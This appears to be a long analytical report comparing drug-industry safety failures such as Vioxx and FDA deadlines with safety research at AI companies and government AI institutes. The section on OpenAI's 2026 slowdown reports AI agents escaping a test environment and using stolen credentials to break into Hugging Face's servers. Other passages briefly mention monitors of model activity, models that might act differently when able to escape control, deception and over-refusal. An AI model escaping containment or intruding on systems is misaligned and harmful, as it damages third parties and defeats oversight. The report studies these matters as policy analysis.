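VIGOR's result could mean that Vioxx caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them, as aspirin does by making blood less likely to clot. The trial could not show which was true because nobody in it took a placebo. The VIGOR paper presented the difference in heart attacks as a benefit of naproxen.

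Naproxen would have had to prevent most heart attacks to explain the whole difference between the two drugs. Later studies of ordinary patients suggested that it reduced heart attacks by about 14%, and the studies that Merck funded found more protection than the others. If Vioxx had been harmless, four heart attacks on naproxen would have implied about five on Vioxx (4 ÷ 0.86), not 20. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. The heart attack rate on Vioxx was five times the rate on naproxen, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 20, which excludes the ratio of about 1.2 that a 14% reduction from naproxen would produce.

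The *New England Journal of Medicine* article on Merck's trial left out three of the 20 heart attacks. The journal's editors wrote in *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) that at least two of the article's authors had known about the three heart attacks more than four months before publication. The editors also found that someone had deleted other data on heart problems from the manuscript two days before it was first submitted. According to the Canadian medical journal CMAJ, Merck replied that the three heart attacks had happened after the trial's planned cut-off date.

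Omitting three cases made little difference to the overall result, since even 17 against 4 was alarming. It mattered more for the claim in the company's article that the extra risk affected only patients who should already have been taking aspirin for their hearts. All three missing cases were among the other patients, and including them changed that group's count from 9 against 4 to 12 against 4. The FDA published the full figures on its website in February 2001. The journal's editors saw them that year but did not publicly question the article until 2005.

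Merck also held back evidence from two trials in patients with Alzheimer's disease. In April 2001, its own analysis showed significantly more deaths among those taking Vioxx, but the company neither told the FDA nor published the analysis promptly, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*. In *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, written for the company, Heinley (2006) called any suggestion that Merck had acted improperly "simply false".

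Regulators were slow too. *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)* reports that authorities in Australia and elsewhere accepted the naproxen explanation. The FDA received VIGOR's results in June 2000, and by the end of that year, its files and Merck's trials together contained enough data to show that Vioxx roughly doubled the risk of a heart attack. Vioxx's label did not carry a warning about heart attacks and strokes until April 2002.

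### A rival painkiller and the 2004 withdrawal

Merck's Vioxx competed with Celebrex (celecoxib), a similar painkiller that went on sale a few months earlier. Garret FitzGerald, a pharmacologist whose research suggested that such drugs might promote blood clots, proposed that Merck and a competitor study the danger. Both companies answered "Thank you and goodbye", according to Prospect's *How Merck made a killing*, although Merck did follow up his findings without him. If the danger came from the way both drugs worked, a study by either company could have damaged its own sales as well as its rival's. That gave both companies a reason not to investigate, but there is little direct evidence of how much the rivalry affected Merck's decisions.

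Merck paid for the research that ended Vioxx's sales. Its APPROVe trial tested whether the drug could prevent bowel polyps, which can become cancerous, and the plan also covered cardiovascular safety. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005) reported in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* that 46 of the 1,287 patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or other clotting problem, compared with 26 of the 1,299 on placebo. An outside safety board recommended stopping the trial, and Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004. Less than three months later, researchers reported that Celebrex had also caused heart problems in a polyp trial, according to NEJM Clinician.

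The article on APPROVe stated that the extra risk became apparent only after 18 months. The journal corrected this in 2006, and its statistical consultant said the data could not show that a shorter course was safe, according to NEJM Clinician (2006).

More than 80 million people had taken Vioxx. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events* multiplies that number by the 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients in the APPROVe trial to suggest a possible 1.3 million worldwide. This estimate is probably too high, because trial patients were supposed to take the drug daily for three years and many ordinary users took it for much less time. Even a tenth of that number would far exceed the combined deaths in the aircraft and spacecraft accidents described earlier.

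### How a sound trial can favour its sponsor

Vioxx is one case, but researchers have compared thousands of company-sponsored trials with other trials. Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers on the subject in its 2017 review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*.

| Finding in industry-sponsored studies | Ratio to other studies | 95% interval |
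|---|---|---|
| Results showed that the product worked | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Overall conclusions favoured the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Results on harm favoured the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 |
| Conclusions agreed with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

If half of independent studies found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of industry-sponsored ones did. The evidence on harm, which matters most for safety, is much weaker. It comes from only four papers, and the interval is too wide to show whether sponsorship makes a difference.

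Industry-sponsored studies did at least as well as other studies on the standard tests of quality. They were better at blinding, which means keeping patients and researchers from knowing who received which treatment, and the reviewers found no difference in how well the two groups of studies assigned patients at random. But these tests do not assess whether a trial's research question was useful.

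Suppose a new painkiller helps 58% of patients, an older one helps 60%, and a placebo helps 40%. The company selling the new drug will report a success if it compares the drug with the placebo, but not if it compares it with the older drug. Both trials could be honest. A company can also make its drug look safer by comparing it with a high dose of a competitor, or by ending a trial before a slow harm appears. A small trial can also miss a harm. If a drug doubles the rate of heart attacks from 0.4% to 0.8%, a trial with 500 patients in each group would have, on average, two heart attacks in one group and four in the other, and the researchers could truthfully report no significant difference.

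Sponsors also usually control the data. Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche (2012), in *Sponsors’ participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials*, examined 69 industry trials that *The Lancet* published in 2008 and 2009. Academic authors entered the data independently of the sponsor and its contractors in only one trial. A company that controls the data can choose which outcomes to emphasize and which trials to publish.

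Companies might also get better results because they test only products that already look promising. A firm that has spent years on a drug probably knows more about its chances than a university does. This could explain some of the favourable results, but it would not explain why conclusions matched results less often in industry-sponsored studies than in other studies.

Shared funding may slightly reduce bias towards the sponsor's product. Among 409 heavily cited industry-sponsored trials, 92% of those funded by industry alone favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those with shared funding, according to *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*. The difference may not be due to outside money, because companies may keep their most promising products for trials they fund alone.

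### Companies post more results than universities

A US law passed in 2007 requires companies, universities and other sponsors to post the results of many trials on the government website ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of finishing the main data collection. Companies have complied better than publicly funded researchers.

In a 2015 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Anderson and colleagues studied 13,327 trials that ended between 2008 and 2012 and were probably subject to the law.

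| Funder | Posted results within a year | Posted by September 2013 | Posted or had a legal reason for delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 17.0% | 41.5% | About 80% |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 8.1% | 38.9% | About 50% |
| Other government bodies and universities | 5.7% | 27.7% | 42% to 45% |

The last column is an estimate from a smaller sample, but it is the fairest comparison. The law lets a company delay posting results while it seeks approval for a new product, so many of the company trials without results were within the law. Most of the missing results from the NIH, the US government's medical research agency, did not qualify for this delay.

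Compliance with the rules on reporting trial results later improved, but companies still complied more often than universities. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre reported in *The Lancet* in 2020 that sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of 4,209 trials and had eventually posted them for 64%. The odds of compliance were about three times as high for companies as for universities and other sponsors outside industry and the US government. They were about 12 times as high for sponsors with many trials as for those with few, so experience and administrative staff may matter more than ownership. Many universities leave reporting to individual researchers. *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* reported an earlier survey in which only 35% of academic organizations had a policy on reporting results.

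*Methodology of clinical trials on sodium-glucose cotransporter 2 inhibitors registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* reports that 46.1% of industry-funded trials of this class of diabetes drugs had posted results, compared with 11.2% of other trials. Most trials in the study were not legally required to report results, so these figures reflect voluntary disclosure more than compliance with the law. Sponsors had posted results for almost 90% of the trials that were required to report.

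In March 2026, the FDA (2026) sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that appeared to lack required results. According to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA reminds more than 2,200 sponsors and researchers to disclose trial results*, Marty Makary, then the agency's commissioner, accused companies of "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results", although some of the trials were publicly funded. King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* reports that results were missing for 29.6% of the trials the agency analysed. The FDA did not disclose which years it examined, so the figure does not show whether compliance has improved since 2020.

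The FDA can fine sponsors up to $10,000 a day for failing to post trial results, according to RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*, but it did not issue its first formal notice of noncompliance until 2021, 14 years after Congress passed the law requiring sponsors to post them. Companies may comply more often than universities because they need the FDA's approval for their next drug, which a university may never seek. Posting results also does not stop a company from choosing a comparison that flatters its drug.

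### Approvals just before a deadline

Regulators also face time pressure. In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency accepted deadlines for reviewing their applications. It has six months for drugs that offer an important advance. For other drugs, it had 12 months at first and 10 after 1997. If the FDA missed too many deadlines, it risked losing fees that paid for its staff.

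Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found that drug approvals clustered just before the FDA's review deadlines. Under the six-month limit, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. No such peak existed before 1992. Among 337 drugs, those that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of later receiving a "boxed" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, and 6.9 times the odds of leaving the market for safety reasons.

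The FDA had disputed an earlier version of this research, which Carpenter published with other colleagues in 2008. He admitted omitting four or five boxed warnings but said the agency's records also had errors, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Before the corrections, 14% of drugs approved near a deadline had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of others. Afterwards, the figures were 15% of 88 drugs and 5% of 226. That is only about 13 drugs and 11 drugs, so a few disputed cases can noticeably change the result.

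In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli then challenged the 2012 study too. After correcting what they considered clear errors and adding other possible explanations, they found the link "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli was an FDA economist defending his own agency, but others can check the data.

Drugs with worrying side effects might win approval close to the deadline because reviewers take longer to assess them. Carpenter and colleagues controlled for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience, but not for how worrying the evidence had looked. However, their comparison group included drugs that took even longer and missed the deadline, which makes this explanation somewhat less likely.

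Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, avoid part of this difficulty by using approval dates. Month-ends and holidays have no connection with how dangerous a drug is, although companies can influence when a review ends by choosing when to apply. Approvals surge at the end of the month and before holidays, and about 20% come in December, compared with the 8% expected from an even spread. Drugs approved in these surges are associated with more hospitalizations and deaths.

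Together, these studies moderately support the idea that regulators do worse work when rushed, much as scientists produced poorer protein structures when racing. They do not show that the deadlines were a mistake, because patients also suffer when a good drug arrives late.

### Studies promised after approval

The FDA sometimes approves a drug before the evidence is complete, on condition that the company keeps studying it. Under "accelerated approval", for example, a company can show that a cancer drug shrinks tumours, start selling it, and then run a trial to confirm that patients benefit. For 32 such approvals between 2009 and 2018, the typical trial before approval had 164 patients and the typical confirmatory trial had 520, according to *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents*.

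Companies complete many of these studies, but often late. Woloshin and colleagues followed up studies that companies had agreed to, or that the FDA had required, in 2009 and 2010. They reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2017 that after five or six years, companies had finished just over half and had not started about a fifth.

*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs approved between 2011 and 2020. Of these, 33 had moved to regular approval, 11 had left the market and 8 still had accelerated approval. These figures don't show how many companies completed their trials, because a company may withdraw a drug after finishing a trial that failed or without finishing one. The FDA took safety action on 36 of the drugs, usually a new warning, typically about two years after approval. The study didn't compare these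 drugs with drugs given regular approval, so it cannot show whether accelerated approval made them riskier.

Once a drug is on sale, its maker may profit from delaying the confirmatory trial. If a drug earns $400 million a year and has a 30% chance of failing the trial and leaving the market, each year of delay is worth an expected $120 million to the company. The FDA can threaten to withdraw the drug, but patients who believe it helps them may object.

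Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, won accelerated approval in 2011. Its confirmatory trial, published in 2019, found no benefit, but the manufacturer fought to keep it on sale, and the FDA did not withdraw its approval until April 2023. A law passed in December 2022 lets the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, while the company's reason to cooperate is strongest.

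## Safety research at AI companies

AI companies in the United States can release a model without a regulator's approval, whereas drug companies must run trials before they can sell a medicine. Some states now require the largest AI developers to publish safety plans, but companies still mostly decide for themselves how much safety research to do.

Most of the public evidence concerns three competitors: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021; and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Their safety researchers work mainly on alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and evaluations (testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour).

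### What the companies publish

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared five companies (the three above, Meta and Microsoft) with six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and used a language model to help pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability. They divided credit for each paper among institutions in proportion to the number of authors from each.

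The companies wrote 30% of the papers on generative AI but received 60% of the citations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations on safety and reliability than any of the six universities. Safety made up 16% of the companies' papers, compared with 12% of the universities'.

These totals depend heavily on a few famous papers. The data exclude OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations, while all of OpenAI's other papers had 17,709 combined. A paper about a popular product may also attract citations whether or not it improves safety.

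Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with topics on a list of sensitive uses and risks that arise once people use a model.

| Topic | University papers | Company papers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |
| All generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 | 2.3 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 |
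| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |

As the economics of product safety would predict, companies did relatively well on accuracy, which paying customers notice, and badly on misinformation, which mostly hurts other people. But the counts are small and come from keyword searches of titles and abstracts. Universities may also publish more on medicine simply because many run hospitals. Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a belief among researchers that extreme future dangers matter most.

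Safety papers rose from 0.3% of accepted papers at the three main machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, not counting that year's NeurIPS. These figures come from using a language model to classify 55,794 papers by title and abstract. Google DeepMind staff helped write 107 of the roughly 2,300 safety papers, OpenAI staff 74 and Anthropic staff 51. Even if none of these papers overlap, they make up only about a tenth of the total.

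AI companies publish much of their research on their own websites. Among 378 research posts and papers listed there up to 2025, the share about safety rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. The fall at Anthropic may not be real, because the count did not include a separate blog where the company publishes much of its alignment research.

### How secrecy distorts the count

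Companies rarely publish research that would help a rival build a better model, so the share of their published papers that are about safety is a poor measure of how much of their research effort goes to safety. Suppose a company has 50 safety researchers and 950 other researchers, and every five researchers write one paper a year. The company publishes all 10 safety papers but only 10 of the other 190. Half of its published papers are then about safety, although only 5% of its researchers work on it. If the company later publishes only five of the other papers a year, safety's share rises to two-thirds even though the amount of safety research hasn't changed.

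Secrecy can also hide safety findings. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's publications fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and cited Financial Times reporting that the company might be holding research back for competitive reasons. The newspaper reported in 2025 that DeepMind delayed "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. The drop may also reflect DeepMind's change from a pure research laboratory into the developer of Gemini, Google's main AI product.

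### OpenAI's promise of computing power

Computing power is a better measure of effort than papers, because a company can't train its next product on chips that its safety researchers are using. In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), OpenAI made an unusually specific promise to devote, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. A new Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike would lead the work. It planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on a very large scale.

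The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If a company's computing capacity triples every year, a fifth of its original capacity is 20% of the total in the first year but less than 1% in the fourth.

The team apparently never received even that much computing power. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people who knew the team's work. They said its allocation never came close to 20% and that senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. One said OpenAI never told the team whether the pledge meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. Tech Brew cites a later New Yorker report that the team received about 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

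Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not answer his questions. The company could argue that alignment work by other teams counted towards the pledge, since the announcement said many teams would contribute. But when Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote publicly that his team had been "struggling for compute", which supports Kahn's main point.

OpenAI dissolved the team of about 25 that month, after both its leaders had left. The team was ten months into a four-year programme. When the AEC diverted money meant for reactor safety, critics could compare its spending with what Congress had voted. OpenAI had published no way to measure whether it was keeping its pledge, and outsiders learned of the shortfall only because staff talked to reporters.

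### Safety teams at OpenAI after 2024

OpenAI has reorganized its safety work several times since.

| Date | Team | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness | Disbanded when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned |
| Early 2026 | Mission Alignment, seven people | Disbanded, with staff moved to other teams |
| July 2026 | Safety teams generally | Placed under a vice-president of research and safety |
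| Late July 2026 | Preparedness, which assessed catastrophic risks | Disbanded, according to the Financial Times; OpenAI denies this |

Not all of these changes show a loss of safety research. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes that team's job as promoting the company's mission, so closing it may have affected little technical work. On the Preparedness team, TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that its specialists in cyber, biological and other risks all report to the head of safety. Both sides agree that senior staff now handle separate risks, and disagree mainly about whether a team still exists.

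A serious argument for putting safety staff inside research teams is that it would give them an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, made this argument to employees, according to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Researchers in a separate department may find a flaw after it has become expensive to fix. But staff who report to the people building a product have less power to delay it. NASA's Marshall centre had this weakness before the *Challenger* accident.

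Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated in 2024 that nearly half of the company's staff working on long-term risks had left (Fortune, 2024). Some joined Anthropic, so the field lost less than OpenAI did. Sources also told Fortune (2024) that staff had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o, a major model, before its release.

In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI said they had broken rules on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns". Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests. Korbak said managers had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate an accident.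 Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but the three warned that the episode had made colleagues less willing to speak. Haire's removal as a research manager after the AEC's cooling hearings led to a similar dispute.

### Promises to stop

Companies also set rules for themselves. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Under its "if-then" commitments, if a model became capable of something dangerous, such as helping to make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place or pause. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one.

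The rules did prompt some research. To meet its own standard for biological and chemical risks, Anthropic developed classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, and it began using the full set of safeguards in May 2025.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons: tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, the US government had become less interested in safety rules, and the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. As an example of the first problem, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which was not enough to prove that they were dangerous. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models exist by the time such studies finish.

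Competition mattered too. Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments" while "competitors are blazing ahead", and Firstpost quotes a company statement that cites "heightened competition". Anthropic reasoned like the careful developer in the two-developer race whose rival is careless.

Anthropic now publishes safety goals and grades its own progress, but does not treat the goals as binding. It also promises to report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. A later revision of its policy lets a trust that oversees the company request such reviews and approve the reviewers. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, some critics concluded that voluntary safety commitments are worthless.

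Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy led to real safeguards, but its commitment to pause lasted only while it was easy to keep. Anthropic says it rewrote the policy before reaching the levels at which compliance might have become impossible. The company no longer promises to pause, though in April 2026 it added wording to say that it remains free to. The policy had gone through nine versions by July 2026, the date of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

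OpenAI had loosened its framework in a similar way in April 2025. It would consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one, according to Fortune (2025). A clause like this lets the least careful company set the standard for everyone. Google DeepMind tightened its framework in April 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reports that the company began tracking some risks earlier and raised its security standard against misuse, so competition has not weakened every framework.

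### OpenAI's slowdown in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Early evidence also suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached OpenAI's "critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for models at that threshold during development, not only at release.

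OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August. The company also expanded its monitoring. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If staff cannot rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes of an alert, they are supposed to stop the work.

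OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity. This spending does not fulfill the company's earlier pledge, because it covers only part of its computing and pays mostly for running safeguards, not for research. OpenAI still accepted this large, recurring cost without a law requiring it.

The slowdown shows that a company in a race can stop, at least briefly. But OpenAI acted after its own systems had broken into another firm, when continuing risked another embarrassing accident. SpaceX was in a similar position after its capsule exploded on the test stand. Neither case shows that a company would stop before a danger had caused visible damage. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also began rewriting its framework. The company later released Astra models to the public.

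### What companies can do that outsiders cannot

The best argument for safety research inside companies is their access to the models. Only a model's developer can study it throughout training, inspect records of how millions of people use it, and change how it works within a week. A university team usually gets only the finished model and often cannot see its internal activity. Companies can also afford far more computing power, and they pay well enough to attract many of the field's best-known researchers.

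Some safety research also improves the product. A business will pay more for an AI agent that follows instructions and does not invent facts or delete files. This gives companies a steady reason to study reliability, much as electricity sales give reactor owners one to prevent breakdowns. The incentive is weaker for a danger that customers would never notice, such as a model that behaves well in ordinary use but would act differently given a chance to escape control.

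Rivals can also test each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in mid-2025 with some safeguards switched off, and both published their results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with harmful requests more readily than Anthropic's models, but that o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's models overall. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of whether models invent facts, which kept errors down but made the models less useful.

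Testing by a rival is a stronger check than a company's report on itself, because the rival has the skill to find faults and little reason to hide them. But the companies took part voluntarily, and the exercise covered models that were already on sale. It resembled the visits that American nuclear operators make to each other's plants, but it lacked the mutual insurer and the regulator that give those visits some force.

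### AI systems as safety researchers

Anthropic has since made progress on the kind of automated researcher that OpenAI's Superalignment team set out to build. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten measurable faults in small, openly available models. The faults included deception and sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. The agents' best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

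If AI agents can do much of the work of safety research, a company can expand that research quickly by giving it more chips, without finding and hiring more people. How the company divides its computing power also matters more, because the same agents could be used to make models more capable.

The agents had a score to improve, though, and many important safety problems don't have one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether AI models could tell which of two safety research proposals was better. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time, so even the best result is only modest evidence of judgement. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and one below it.

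A company that relied on agents could therefore make rapid progress on faults it can already measure while neglecting the others, much as the AEC concentrated on large pipe breaks.

### Anthropic's change of direction in interpretability

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team narrowed its aims, moving away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards safety work that could prove useful within 18 months (Jack Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, December 2026). A full explanation had proved difficult, while work on methods that translate a model's internal activity into text was going better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on these methods, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

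Scientific difficulty is the best-supported reason for the change. The team emphasizes it, and Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers had similarly turned towards practical work in 2025 after disappointing results with a popular technique.

Difficulty alone does not explain the 18-month limit, because a team that thought it had 20 years might respond to a failed approach by trying another ambitious one. The limit makes more sense if the researchers expect much more powerful systems soon, so that slower work would arrive too late to help. They might also expect AI systems to take over the long-term research before people could finish it.

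There is less evidence that competition caused the shift. Better monitors could help Anthropic sell its models to cautious businesses, but they are also useful for safety, and there is no public evidence that commercial managers asked for the change. Competition may have contributed indirectly, because the race is one reason the researchers have so little time. If Anthropic keeps the team's staff and computing power at their present level, that would be evidence against the idea that it is cutting back on safety to keep up with competitors.

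Institutions outside AI companies may now have to do more of the slow safety research. Interpretability is the largest safety topic at the main conferences, with 657 papers since 2019, so universities have people who could continue it. These researchers would need money and access to strong models. In spaceflight, public funding filled a similar gap by supporting early research on heat shields.

### Calls to slow down

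Many people inside the companies now say the race is moving too fast. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him.

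*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes a law for the leading developers. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block dangerous training. A company that built a much stronger model might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The suspicion is reasonable, because a rich company can afford testing and paperwork that a start-up cannot, and a rule that slows everyone equally would protect whoever is ahead. Warnings about powerful AI also advertise the companies that make it.

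The proposed law would apply to the leading developers, including Anthropic, and would let officials stop Anthropic's training runs. A company that wanted only to keep out newcomers could have asked for a rule that restricted it less, such as an expensive licence. The employees' letter is harder to explain by self-interest, since many signers probably own shares that could lose value if their companies slowed down.

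The calls for a slowdown are good evidence that people in the industry feel pressure to move faster than they think is safe. They are weaker evidence of what the companies would do under a rule, because an executive risks little by asking for one until a legislature takes up the idea. The companies' actions without a rule are more informative. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause seven months before its chief executive called for a slowdown, and OpenAI paused for two weeks only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

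## Government AI safety institutes

In 2023, Britain and the United States each set up a government institute to test AI models and study their risks. Neither institute has a model of its own to release, whereas an AI company's safety researchers work for managers who want to release theirs. By 2026, the British institute had about eight times the American one's budget and was publishing several times a month, while the American one had stopped publishing its reports.

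### How the British institute grew

In June 2023, the British science department (DSIT) had one AI researcher, the first chair of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) recalled on the institute's website. Rishi Sunak's government launched the institute that November. It had two dozen researchers by early 2024, according to its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*. It now has more than 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to DSIT's latest annual report.

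The UK's AI Security Institute was originally called the AI Safety Institute. Kyle (2025), then the science secretary, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. The institute nevertheless went on studying whether models behave as their developers intend. It has also continued through two changes of prime minister, one of which brought a different party to power.

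In 2025, the government pledged £240 million for the institute, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, which would be £60 million a year over four years. In October 2026, HM Treasury announced another £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, without giving a period. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts this to $161 million, which would fund the American centre at its present budget for 16 years.

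### The American centre

The American institute is part of the Commerce Department and has also changed its name. It was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until recently, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence".

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year. In April 2026, the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has filled in since. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports. Two former officials said the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Both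 spoke anonymously to protect people who still work there.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | About $80 million before the October increase | $10 million |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | "Tiny", with recent departures |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with major developers | Voluntary agreements since the Biden administration |
| Publications in 2026 | About 40 online posts by late October | Reports stopped by August |
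| Place in government | Science department, moving to the prime minister's office | Commerce Department, reporting informally to the White House |

The American centre did useful work until recently. It tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model with UK AISI in late 2024, and in July 2026 the two institutes published an assessment of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

Competition may explain some of the difference between the two countries. The United States has most of the leading AI companies and sees itself as racing China, so an American official who warns about a model may seem to be holding back their own country. Britain has less to lose from a critical report about an American company. But personnel disputes and the two governments' attitudes to regulation could also explain the difference, and two countries are too few to separate these causes.

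### Reporting to the president or prime minister

Some critics of the new American arrangement worry that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence, and perhaps more money.

The second argument has a precedent at Sandia, whose engineers could not get an unsafe nuclear missile taken off alert until a senator took an interest. A small office deep in the Commerce Department could have the same trouble getting anyone to act on a finding of danger.

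Britain is also moving its institute closer to the head of government. A minister told parliament that the institute would join the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Computer Weekly reported in July 2026. So closeness to the head of government can't by itself explain the American centre's troubles. Publication matters more, because readers can compare a published result with what the government then says and does. There is no public evidence that the White House has changed any of the centre's findings, but now that the centre has stopped publishing, outsiders would struggle to notice if it did.

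An AI institute could also copy the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose recommendations require a public answer from the energy secretary.

### Testing by permission

UK AISI advertises "priority access to top models" to potential recruits. In June 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of a handful of organisations with pre-release access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

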